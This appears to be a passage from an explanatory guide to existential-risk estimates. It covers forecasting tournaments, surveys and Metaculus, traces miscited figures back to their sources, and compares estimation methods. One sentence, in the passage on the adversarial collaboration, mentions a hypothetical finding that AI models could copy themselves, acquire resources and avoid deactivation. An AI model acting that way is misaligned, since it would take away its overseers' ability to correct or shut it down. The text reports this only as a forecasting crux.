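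### What the two groups forecast

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, by Karger and the Forecasting Research Institute, gives these final medians for the period to 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts' figures for AI and nuclear war come from specialists in those subjects.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
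|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% | 7 |
| Extinction from non-human causes | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |

The two groups agreed on the risk from non-human causes, such as asteroids. Karger concludes from this that the experts do not simply exaggerate every small probability. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both groups could consult the same published estimates of how often asteroids strike. It doesn't show how well either group would estimate risks for which no such figures exist.

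The groups were much closer on catastrophe than on extinction. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe implies that the superforecasters thought roughly one catastrophe in nine would end in extinction, while the experts thought nearly one in three would. This is only a rough guide, since medians of separate questions need not be consistent with each other. But it suggests that the groups disagreed at least as much about whether humanity would survive a catastrophe as about whether one would happen.

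The superforecasters' medians for extinction by AI, nuclear war, engineered pathogens and non-human causes also do not match their total. They add up to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% for extinction from any cause.

They also ranked the dangers very differently from Ord. They considered nuclear war about seven times as likely to cause extinction as engineered pathogens, for which their median was 0.01%. Ord thought engineered pandemics were more than 30 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. If a nuclear war could ruin civilisation permanently without killing everyone, Ord's wider definition would raise his figure for nuclear war, which makes the contrast more surprising.

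Within each group, individual estimates differed far more than the two groups' medians did. Seven participants put the chance of extinction by AI at exactly zero. Among the rest, the middle 90% of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal quotes their median estimates as 5% for extinction and 2% for extinction by AI. Both lie between the medians of the superforecasters and the experts, but they fell by several orders of magnitude when the institute reworded the question.

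Some researchers use the tournament's figures in their own work. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy calls its forecasts the "gold standard" for estimating the risk of biological catastrophes, but warns that they may still be wrong. The forecasts are more careful than the 2008 figures because participants worked from definitions several pages long, spent months on the questions and had to give reasons.

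### The failure to converge

The tournament did not produce a consensus. Opinions moved most noticeably on extinction by AI, where the superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38% and the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3%. The experts' final figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times at the start.

Karger is reluctant to attribute even this change to persuasion. Participants had talked to one another, so a statistical test that treats their forecasts as independent is unreliable, and news during those months may have changed their minds. In addition, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, according to figures quoted by a reader of the institute's announcement. Karger thinks the dropouts make persuasion hard to measure but hardly affect the final medians, because the people who stayed rarely changed their minds. This assumes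 that the experts who left had similar views to those who stayed.

Several participants blamed the format. They had to argue in written comment threads with about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. One recalled that he often waited more than a week for a reply, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. Karger followed the discussions as they happened and found some of them excellent, but others reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. Sometimes an expert cited Ord's book and a superforecaster answered that this was only one philosopher's opinion. If many experts relied on Ord, their median does not independently confirm his estimates.

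Karger and colleagues offer a psychological explanation. They find the result puzzling if participants weighed the evidence carefully, but less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when they won't soon be proved wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried the others were.

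Another possible explanation is Karger's suggestion that people have a general view of how fragile or resilient the world is, which affects all their estimates. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, although the technologies involved have little in common. Months of discussion about particular technologies would not necessarily change this general view.

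The discussions of AI fit this suggestion. Both groups expected rapid progress, with a median date for an advanced AI system of 2046 among the experts and 2060 among the superforecasters. They differed more about what would follow. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave this a 2–3% chance. Much of the dispute was about how people would behave, since participants who were less worried were more confident that researchers would learn to align AI with human values and that people would regulate dangerous systems or choose not to use them.

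The institute then ran a smaller project to find out whether more discussion would help. It brought together 22 people in two groups, a worried group that put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25% and a sceptical group that put it at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject, and Karger judged that they understood one another's arguments by the end, but their estimates barely changed.

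They also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. They expected the most useful one to close only about one percentage point of the gap. One candidate was a finding by independent evaluators that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The sceptics said this would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance, so they didn't expect to change their minds.

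Over a longer period, though, the two sides nearly agreed. The worried group gave a 40% chance that within a thousand years AI would either cause extinction or cut the human population by at least half and greatly reduce wellbeing. The sceptics gave 30%. The worried group also gave an 88% chance, and the sceptics 90%, that AI would surpass people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Many of the sceptics evidently thought the danger was real but distant, which is not clear from their estimates for 2100 alone.

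Averaging the experts' and superforecasters' estimates would not settle the matter because, as Karger warns, the truth may not lie between them. Superforecasters have proved their skill mainly on political and economic questions over a year or two. Experts know more about new technology, but they may have chosen their field because they were already worried. Both groups could be wrong in the same direction. They were about equally accurate on short-run questions, so results so far do not favour either group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also reports no clear relation between this accuracy and views about long-run risk. The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk, but that skill shows only that they understood their fellow participants well.

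### Surveys of AI researchers and safety specialists

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and published the results in early 2024. They started from a list of people who had published AI research, so it is clearer than in the tournament which population the respondents came from. Those who replied may still have been unusually interested in the subject. Only 17% of the researchers invited to the previous survey, in 2022, took part.

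The researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. This is closer to existential catastrophe than to extinction. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, says in its *FAQ* that it randomly assigned three versions of the question. The median answer to each version was either 5% or 10%.

One version of the question covered the next hundred years, and the others had no time limit. AI Impacts argues that if the chance within a century is 5%, the chance over all time must be at least 5%, so the answers support a general estimate of 5% or more. The arithmetic is correct, but the general estimate doesn't show how soon the researchers expected the danger. AI has advanced a great deal since the survey, so the survey's medians are best read as a record of opinion in 2023.

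A February 2026 survey of a very different group produced much higher figures. Its respondents were due to attend a summit of leading people in AI safety and existential risk, and 59 of them agreed to make their answers public. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause, was 25%, and their mean estimate was 34%.

The 2026 survey measures concern among people who lead work on preventing the danger, so it can't show whether AI researchers in general have changed their minds since 2023. People who consider the danger small seldom make a career of preventing it, and they are even less likely to become leaders in the field. Comparing the two surveys therefore can't establish that experts have become several times more worried.

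### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website on which anyone can make forecasts and earn points for accuracy. In November 2017 the user jzima posted the site's simplest question on the subject, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* In January 2025 the combined forecast from 1,285 forecasters was 1%, with a range from 0.1% to 8%. By October 2025 the number of forecasters had risen to about 1,800, and the combined forecast was still 1%, the same as the superforecasters' median in 2022.

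Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, report a higher figure from Metaculus, 5% in March 2026, with AI responsible for about three percentage points of it. But this is a mean, and it covers "extinction (or almost extinction)".

Either difference could account for most of the gap. According to Aird's database, the simple extinction question had a median of 1% and a mean of 8% in July 2019. Near-extinction is also much more likely than extinction. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 22% chance that humanity would die out within 20 years if its population fell below 400 million, about a twentieth of its present size. If extinction could happen only in this way, a 1% chance of extinction would imply roughly a 4.5% chance of the population falling below 400 million.

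*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* objects that Metaculus forecasts seem to contradict each other. When it was written, the forecasts gave a 0.3% chance of extinction by 2100, but either 12.16% or 3.66% for a population loss of more than 95%, depending on how the site combined the answers. The extinction figure is compatible with either of the others if survivors of such a disaster would usually recover or at least avoid dying out. But the two figures for population loss are for the same event, and one is more than three times the other.

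Metaculus has a further problem, which Growiec and Prettner mention in a note. Forecasters who wrongly predict survival won't be around to lose points, so the scoring gives them a reason to predict survival whatever they believe. This affects forecasts of lesser disasters much less, because some forecasters would survive to be scored. In October 2025 the site's forecasters gave a 33% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100. That is higher than either group's forecast of a catastrophe in the 2022 tournament, even though Metaculus's extinction forecast was no higher than the superforecasters'. We would expect this contrast if the scoring held down the extinction forecast, but Metaculus users may simply believe that people are good at surviving disasters.

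## Tracing a quoted figure to its source

Most people see these numbers second-hand, in a news story, an encyclopedia or another scholar's footnote. Whoever repeats a number may drop a word, add a date or redo the arithmetic. To catch such changes, a reader has to find the first publication and check its exact wording, including the outcome, the period and any phrase such as "at least". The reader also needs to know when people made the judgement, which may be years before the document that quotes it, and whether they meant it as an estimate at all.

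### Rees: from civilisation to extinction

Rees's odds in 2003 were for the survival of "our present civilisation", but an online encyclopedia's article on his book reports that he gave a probability of around 50% for human extinction before 2100. Vox reported in a 2018 headline that he gave "humanity a 50-50 chance of surviving the 21st century", though at about the same time he told Undark that the end of the species was "most unlikely". One British edition of the book was subtitled *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-first Century?*, and a reader who knows only the cover and the odds will naturally take the odds as the answer to that question.

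Some writers quote Rees correctly but then treat his figure as an estimate of something else. Torres (2016), in *Existential Risks Are More Likely to Kill You Than Terrorism*, reports that Rees gave civilisation a fifty-fifty chance. But in the next two paragraphs Torres treats this as a 50% chance of existential catastrophe, and concludes that the average person may be 50 times more likely to encounter one than to die in a car accident. The same article gives Bostrom's 25% an end date of 2100, although Bostrom gave none.

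Even careful labelling doesn't always prevent this. Aird records that Rees was writing about civilisation, but the database also includes his estimate in an average of eight estimates of "total risk", which gives a mean of 18.2% per century. Rees's estimate of 51% is by far the highest of the eight, and without it the mean would be 13.5%.

### The Stern Review: from assumption to estimate

The economist Nicholas Stern led the *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, which the British government published in 2006. Economists weigh the cost of cutting emissions now against harm avoided much later by using a discount rate, which reduces the value of a benefit for each year of delay. One reason to discount is that humanity may go extinct before the benefit arrives. The *Stern Review* allowed for this by assuming a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. On that assumption alone, a benefit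 a hundred years away keeps 90.5% of its value.

A rough figure is good enough for this purpose. If the team had assumed 0.01% a year, the distant benefit would have kept 99% of its value, a modest difference. As estimates of extinction risk, however, 0.1% and 0.01% differ by a factor of ten. Rowe and Beard (2018) warn in *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments* that different uses demand different levels of accuracy, so a probability chosen to set a discount rate is easy to misapply elsewhere. In *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)* (2007), Stern's colleagues called their own long-run modelling "grossly simplistic", said this was inevitable, and described the modelling as supplementary to their main argument.

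Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, restated the assumption as a 9.5% risk over a hundred years. He accurately wrote that the Review "used" the annual figure and that this was equivalent to "assuming" the larger one. But he put this in a footnote to a sentence about typical estimates of existential risk, beside the 19% from the 2008 conference survey, so someone reading quickly could mistake it for another estimate.

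Four years later the Global Challenges Foundation published *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016). Peter Sandman, a specialist in risk communication, traced what happened to the figure next in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016). In the body of the report, Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues wrote that the Review had "suggested" a 0.1% annual chance of extinction. In a full-page pull-quote, this became an "estimate" which, if correct, meant that a typical person was over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash.

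The Atlantic made the comparison the centre of a story on 29 April 2016. Meyer's *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* (2016) said only that the Review had "estimated" the risk, and it turned the 9.5% into the foundation's own estimate. The same day, Harthorne (2016) summarised the story for the website Newser under the headline *Death by Human Extinction Far More Likely Than by Car Crash*, which stated the comparison unconditionally. A post by HughPickens.com on the technology site Slashdot, *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely*, also attributed the 0.1% to the foundation and described it as the risk from climate change or an accidental nuclear war, although the figure began as an assumption about whether future people would exist.

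A critic on Tumblr soon pointed out that Stern had never offered the number as an empirical estimate. The Global Priorities Project, the Oxford group where most of the report's authors worked, conceded the point in a published list of errata, linked to the critic's post and got The Atlantic to change its story. The magazine added a note admitting that it had presented "an economic modeling assumption" as "a vetted scholarly estimate". Sandman noticed a new mistake in the note, which gave the annual chance as .01, ten times too high.

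Another critic, in *Atrocious Math Mars Atlantic “Mass Extinction” Article* (2016), objected that the article compared the risk of extinction over a century with the risk of a car crash over a shorter lifetime. The objection is fair, but correcting for it changes little. Americans' annual chance of dying in a car crash was 1 in 9,395, according to Geier's *Don’t Worry About Car Crashes, You’re Just Going to Die* (2016). Over an average American lifetime of about 79 years, that comes to about 0.84%, while a 0.1% annual risk of extinction comes to 7.6%, so extinction would still be nine times as likely. The comparison fails because nobody had estimated the 0.1% figure.

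The original version continued to circulate after the correction. Two months later Torres acknowledged that the number was "merely a useful assumption", but still based the comparison with car accidents on it. In Vice's *The Looming Extinction of Humankind, Explained*, Torres and the philosopher Peter Boghossian again called it an assumption, but also "a whopping 9.5 percent probability". An undated encyclopedia article, *Global catastrophic risk*, attributes the comparison to the foundation as an estimate for the "average American". Despite their own warning, Rowe and Beard list the Review in their appendix under climate change and give its probability of human extinction by the end of the century as 10%. Aird left the figure out of the database because it "was not actually meant as an estimate".

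Sandman thinks the mistake did little damage to the report's main argument, that people who take precautions against unlikely car crashes should also take them against unlikely catastrophes. That seems right, because the argument still holds if the chance of extinction is much smaller, although the claim that people are more likely to die that way than in a car crash does not. He also gives an example of the same confusion from 2004, when an economist at the US Centers for Disease Control ran assumptions about a fairly mild influenza pandemic through a computer model, which produced a range of 2 million to 7.4 million deaths. News organisations widely reported this as the number of deaths the agency predicted from bird flu.

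### Leslie: errors in conversion and copying

Leslie put the risk of extinction over five centuries at 30% or more, which some people have converted to "around 9%" per century. That is too high, because a 9% risk in every century would give a total of 38% over five (1 − 0.91^5). At a constant rate, a 30% risk over five centuries is 6.9% per century (1 − 0.7^(1/5)). Dividing 30% by five gives 6%, which is a little too low. Whoever produced the 9% may have spread the 30% over four centuries by mistake, which gives 8.5%.

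Defending the 9% on the ground that Leslie's 30% was a minimum would make it a new guess about what he believed rather than a conversion of what he wrote. The 6.9% also depends on the risk being the same in every century, which Leslie did not state. If all the danger were split equally between the first two centuries, the same 30% would mean about 16% in each, close to Ord's one in six.

Copying produces errors too. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 2017 paper on biological risks includes an estimate of the existential risk from research on dangerous pathogens. Rowe and Beard describe the calculation as starting from a 0.002–0.1% annual chance that a laboratory accident in the United States causes a pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include research in other countries, which gave 0.016–0.8%. They then guessed that one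 such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to existential catastrophe, giving a final range of 0.0000016–0.00008% a year.

In the May 2020 version of Aird's database, the top of this range is 0.008%, a hundred times too high. Aird also suspected that the estimate covered only natural pandemics. The database records whether Aird had properly read each source, which is a useful warning, and few people who quote a number provide anything like it. The entry is "No" for this source, as it is for Leslie, Rees, and Bostrom's 2002 paper.

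Millett and Snyder-Beattie in turn cited a study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific for their starting range, but Rowe and Beard found no explicit mention of those probabilities in it. A citation therefore doesn't guarantee that the number is in the work cited. The later authors may have calculated it themselves, in which case a reader needs to see their calculation as well as the original study.

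### The Lancet Commission: old forecasts in a new report

In October 2026, The Lancet published the report of its Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, which identified 17 threats. Dockrill (2026) reports in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* that the Commission rated two of them as having "extinction potential" before 2100: nuclear war followed by famine, and the malicious use of AI, including to create biological weapons.

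The Commission gave two probabilities that AI will cause human extinction by 2100: 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from AI specialists. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) traced both to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament and noted that the Commission's report does not name the people who gave them. The figures match the tournament's medians of 0.38% and 3%. The Commission had modelled how much healthy life people might lose to each threat, but it had no historical record from which to model extinction, so it relied on other people's judgement.

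The forecasts were therefore four years old when the Commission published them, and they predated the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The same people could have raised or lowered their estimates since then, so we can't tell from the figures what forecasters or AI specialists thought in 2026. Anderson sets the figures beside Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade and attributes the 3% to "the commission's AI experts", which would mislead readers who skipped the paragraph about the tournament.

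The outcomes may not match either. The tournament's question was about extinction caused by AI, while the Commission's category is malicious use of AI. Someone who mainly fears that an AI system will escape human control could give a high estimate for the first and a low one for the second. A reader would have to check how the tournament defined extinction "caused by" AI before applying the 0.4% or the 3% to malicious use.

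At the launch in Berlin, Natalia Kanem, one of the Commission's chairs, said that the two threats carried a "non-zero risk of human extinction during this very century". This is a very weak claim, since one in a billion is also more than zero. It also doesn't explain why the Commission chose these two threats. Asteroids and supervolcanoes have a non-zero chance of causing extinction this century too, but the Commission left them out because it considered the chance too small. It left out "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, because nobody has made any and it was too early to quantify the danger. The Commission must therefore have had some threshold of probability in mind, but "non-zero" doesn't specify what it was.

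The headlines ranged from careful to false. IFLScience's *Global Experts Identify 17 “Catastrophic” Threats To Human Health This Century* (2026) kept the Commission's phrase "extinction potential". Williams (2026), in *Humanity could become extinct by 2100*, said in the second paragraph that this was not a prediction and that the experts thought the probability was low. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) attributed to The Lancet the view that AI could destroy humanity by 2100, and left nuclear war out of its headline. Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, called the report the first international scientific study to project the likelihood of extinction this century "based on current data", although the AI probabilities were forecasters' opinions from 2022.

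The Russian version of a Die Welt article, *Человечество исчезнет к 2100-му году* ("Humanity will disappear by 2100", 2026), was the furthest from the original. The headline, which the Russian editors may have written, also mentions 17 fatal threats, but the Commission's 17 include obesity, high blood pressure and low educational attainment.

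## Judging the evidence behind a figure

After tracing a figure to its first publication, the next step is to find out what evidence its author had. Some authors had fossil and geological records, which limit what the answer could be, while others had only an opinion that nobody else can inspect. Readers can't tell the difference from the numbers alone, because "1 in 870,000" and "one in 30" look equally like measurements.

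### The record of survival

The best evidence about natural extinction risk is that humans have survived so far. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this survival to put an upper limit on the risk from all natural causes together. Our ancestors lived through undiscovered hazards as well as known ones, so their survival is evidence about the total risk. Adding up the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and other known hazards might leave out hazards nobody has discovered.

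If the risk from natural causes is the same every year, the formula for annual risk given earlier yields the chance of surviving this long. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 the chance would be one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the limit tenfold, to the 1 in 870,000 a year quoted earlier.

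The best-known version of the limit therefore depends on whether it is based on the survival of *Homo sapiens* or of the genus *Homo*. Several species of *Homo* died out during those two million years, while the line that led to modern people continued. The limit for a century is about 1 in 870 for the species and about 1 in 8,700 for the genus. Ord's figures for natural dangers in *The Precipice* add up to about 1 in 5,000, which is above the limit for the genus, but they include collapse without recovery as well as extinction.

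Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their limits against other evidence. Early human species typically lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Mass extinctions have happened about once every 30 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may happen once every 17,000 years, but people in southern Africa seem to have thrived before and after the eruption of Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago.

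Only survivors can look back, so a long record of survival may make the risk of extinction seem lower than it is. Thomas's volcano model, described earlier, gives one answer to this worry. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give another, using the time a species needs to develop science. If this usually took a million years but extinction usually came after a thousand, almost every such species would die out before it had any scientists. The few exceptions would have developed science very quickly, so their scientists would typically find that the species was only about a thousand years old. Human scientists find a record of 200,000 years, which is still strong evidence against so high a risk. In the simplest version of this model, allowing for this selection effect loosens the limits on extinction risk by less than a factor of two, however slowly science tends to develop.

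The reasoning fails if science could not have appeared in much less than 200,000 years, because every species with scientists would then have survived a long time, however high the risk had been. The three researchers find such a rigid timetable implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This shows that the timing of such advances could vary a good deal, but not that people could have invented science within their first 10,000 years.

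More seriously, the survival record is evidence only about risks that have stayed the same or fallen. We can't use it to estimate the risk from nuclear weapons, and it can mislead even about natural hazards if modern life has made people more vulnerable to them. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, argues that modern life has done so. In 1859 a solar storm disrupted telegraph systems. Researchers estimate that such storms occur anywhere from once in 100 years to once in 500, so people have lived through hundreds of them, almost all before there was any electrical equipment to damage. A storm of that size today could disable power networks and satellites. A disease that once killed an isolated group without leaving a trace could now spread around the world. Baum also counts seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an object from space struck the atmosphere or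 the ground and prompted some military reaction, and suggests that someone might mistake a future impact for a nuclear attack.

Most of these examples concern the collapse of civilisation, which has existed for only about 10,000 years, and in its present global form for far less. The survival of foragers through the last ice age is poor evidence that a society dependent on electricity and long supply chains would survive a similar shock. Mani, Erwin and Johnson, in *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, also hold that the danger from natural events has grown as societies have become more complex. The limit is much more reliable for extinction, with pandemics as the main exception. Even for pandemics it is of some use, because anyone who puts the annual risk of extinction by natural disease above 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions have raised the risk at least 14-fold, or 870-fold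 on the tighter limit.

The record for new technologies is too short to help estimate their risk. Baum uses a formula for events that have never happened, in which the annual probability after *n* years is about 1/(3*n*). It gives about two in a million a year based on 200,000 years of human history, and 0.4% a year, or about 35% over a century, based on the 77 years between the first nuclear weapon and his paper. The second estimate is higher only because the period is shorter. The same formula would give anything invented a year ago a 33% chance of destroying humanity in the next year.

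### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

When a disaster has never happened on the scale in question, researchers can study smaller ones and extend the pattern. titotal illustrates this with data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The death tolls follow a power law, so each tenfold increase in the death toll reduces the number of attacks at least that deadly by a constant factor. This pattern is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and extending the line to the whole human population gives a chance of 3 in a billion that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years.

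titotal advises readers not to take this number very seriously. The attacks in the data span about three powers of ten, from a few deaths to a few thousand, and the extension covers another seven. If the line curved very slightly downwards, the result would be at least 1,000 times lower. The slope also changed during the 50 years, with an exponent that varied between 1.5 and 3. Over seven powers of ten, that difference alone changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion (10^(1.5 × 7)).

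The choice of curve matters just as much. Beard and colleagues note that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed a power law for deaths from biological attacks, while another study assumed an exponential distribution for deaths from influenza pandemics. Suppose that one pandemic in ten kills more than a million people. Under a power law where a tenfold higher death toll is always ten times rarer, one in 100 would kill more than ten million, compared with one in ten billion under an exponential curve. It might be hard to tell which curve was right from records of only the smaller pandemics.

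Near misses can add information when disasters are rare. Beard and colleagues give the example of asteroids of a certain size, with a 0.4% chance of one striking in any year. A century of records would have about a 67% chance of containing no strike, and someone who counted only strikes would then conclude that the risk was zero. Counting the asteroids that passed close by would give a better estimate.

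None of this helps if the future differs from the past. The terrorists in the data had no means of killing everyone, so we can't learn from their attacks what people with such means would do. Past data could also make the risk look too high. In the dispute over dangerous influenza research, the virologist Ron Fouchier argued that old accident records make the present danger look greater than it is because laboratories have become safer.

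### Multiplying the steps

Another way to estimate the chance of an unprecedented event is to break it into steps that have happened before or seem easier to judge. The chance of the whole sequence is the chance of the first step, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. Martin Hellman, an engineer best known for cryptography, estimated the risk of nuclear war this way. He used past incidents to estimate how often a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 might arise, and multiplied the probabilities of four events leading from there to war. According to Beard and colleagues, he openly selected his evidence to avoid appearing "alarmist", so his result is better read as a deliberately cautious figure than as his best guess.

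Setting out the steps behind an estimate makes it easier to criticise, but not more accurate. In 2014 and 2015 Fouchier and two critics of his field, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, estimated the chance that influenza research would start a pandemic. They used the same simple model, in which a laboratory worker becomes infected and the safeguards then fail to contain the virus. Beard and colleagues found that the two sides' estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million. If two inputs contributed equally to that gap, the two sides' values for each input would differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

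A common mistake is to multiply the probabilities of the steps as if the steps were independent. titotal gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which comes to 1.6%. But a candidate who survives the early stages has shown strengths that also help in the later ones. If half of all such candidates were strong, with a 90% chance at every stage, and half were weak, with a 10% chance, an unknown candidate would have a 50% chance of passing the first stage, as Silver assumed, but a 27% chance of passing all six.

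The steps towards a catastrophe can be linked in the same way. A government careless enough to let a dangerous pathogen escape may also be slow to contain it, so multiplying the average chances of the two failures gives too low a figure. The links can also make a catastrophe less likely if, for example, a first accident frightens people into taking precautions. The later steps often depend on how people respond to the earlier ones, which is much harder to measure than the rate of laboratory infections.

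Errors in the inputs compound too. If an estimate has five steps and each could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 243 in either direction. Independent errors would partly cancel, so the result would typically be off by a factor of about 12. But when one person supplies all five numbers, the errors are unlikely to be independent, because an optimist will tend to be optimistic at every step.

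More elaborate methods deal with some of these problems. Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that work backwards from a failure to the combinations of events that could produce it. Bayesian networks also allow for links between the events. Rowe and Beard report that a fault-tree study of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia, by Anthony Barrett and colleagues, gave a 90% confidence range of 0.001% to 7% a year. They think policymakers should be alarmed that the top of the range is so high, though some would conclude from its width that nobody knows anything useful about the danger. The top looks doubtful, since a risk of 7% a year would leave only about an 8% chance of getting through 35 years without such a war. But even a tenth of that annual risk would add up to about a 50% chance of war over a century.

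### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter devised and Leslie and others developed, requires no evidence about any particular danger. It returned to the news in June 2026 with an article in Scientific American, Bischoff's *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years* (2026). The News International's *When will humans go extinct* (2026) gives the calculation:

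1. About 117 billion people have been born so far.
2. Call the number who will ever be born *N*, and assume that people alive today are equally likely to be anywhere in the order of births from 1 to *N*.
3. There is then a 95% chance that they are not among the first 5%.
4. If they are not, 117 billion is more than 5% of *N*, so *N* is less than 2.34 trillion.
5. At current birth rates, humanity will reach that total in about 17,100 years.

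On these assumptions, there is a 95% chance that humanity will die out within 17,100 years. The Kyrgyz news site K-News got this backwards in *Математики назвали срок вымирания человечества* ("Mathematicians have named the date of humanity's extinction", 2026), reporting a 95% chance that humanity would last another 17,000 years.

The assumptions behind the 17,000-year figure also imply a 10% chance of extinction within a century. At the birth rate used in the calculation, about 13 billion people will be born in the next hundred years. If humanity then ended, the 117 billion born so far would make up 90% of everyone who ever lived, and people alive today would be in the last tenth. By step 2, the chance of being that late or later is 10%.

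Counting years instead of births greatly changes the result. If the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in humanity's lifetime, and 200,000 years have passed, the chance of extinction within a century is about 0.05%. The argument gives no basis for choosing between years and births, or for deciding whether to include earlier human species. Beard and colleagues found published versions ranging from a less than 2.5% chance of extinction within the next 5,100 years to a 20% chance within the next century.

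A Bayesian version compares particular futures. Suppose one urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10 and another holds balls numbered 1 to 100. Someone picks an urn at random and draws a 7, which is ten times as likely to come from the urn with 10 balls. Similarly, a birth rank of about 100 billion is 1,000 times as likely if 200 billion people ever live as if 200 trillion do. Someone who had given the smaller total a 1% chance and the larger one 99% should now give the smaller total 91%.

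In *Doomsday*, Lampton (2019) accepts this reasoning for two known urns but denies that it applies to humanity, because we don't know that only two totals are possible. If every total is equally likely beforehand, drawing a 7 makes a total between 7 and 70 no more likely than one between 70 and 700, or in any later tenfold range, so a single draw sets no upper limit. Lampton concludes that the argument has no predictive power.

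That conclusion is too strong. Treating every total as equally likely is also an assumption, and it heavily favours enormous totals, because each tenfold range contains ten times as many numbers as the one before. Giving each tenfold range the same weight beforehand produces exactly the 95% limit of 2.34 trillion. The result therefore depends on the starting assumption, and there is no evidence for choosing one over another.

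Lampton also objects that people who discuss the doomsday argument are not a random sample of humanity. They could appear only after the invention of writing, mathematics and probability theory, and would have appeared at about the same point whether humanity had a short or long future. This seems the better objection, though defenders reply that people living so early would still be a tiny minority in a long history.

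Another objection is that a longer history contains more people and so more chances to be one of them, which exactly offsets the improbability of being early. Leslie replied that belonging to a short-lived species isn't surprising, since only people who are born can find themselves anywhere. Philosophers still disagree about this. Either way, the argument would give the same answer for a world with nuclear weapons as for one without them if the same number of people had been born, so it can't be used to measure how dangerous the weapons are.

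### Unaided judgement and the choice of method

Many published estimates have no calculation behind them. Beard and colleagues found that 45% of their sources relied at least partly on the author's or other people's opinions, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. These included every source on AI.

An informed opinion can still be useful, but people are poor at judging small probabilities without help. titotal imagines asking a friend for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. The friend knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be overconfident to say 99% against, so he answers 5%. He has mistaken his own ignorance for a reason to think an eruption likely, and his answer is about 700 times the scientific estimate of about 1 in 14,000.

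Beard and colleagues report that a few hours of training can teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably, but that few people who publish estimates mention having had any. It would also help if experts divided the danger into separate parts or stated how much each piece of evidence changed their minds.

Careful questioning can improve expert opinion too. When David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they doubted that it could happen. He pressed them for a fundamental reason why it could not, and asked what properties such a disease would need. By the end only one still called it impossible, and that forecast was about how people respond to disease, since it assumed that public health services would always stop it.

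Beard and colleagues informally rated ten methods on four criteria. Two of the criteria were "uncertainty", meaning how well a method handles uncertainty, and "accessibility", meaning how easily a small research group could use it. They generally assumed that people would keep reducing risks about as much as they do now.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
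| Analytical arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
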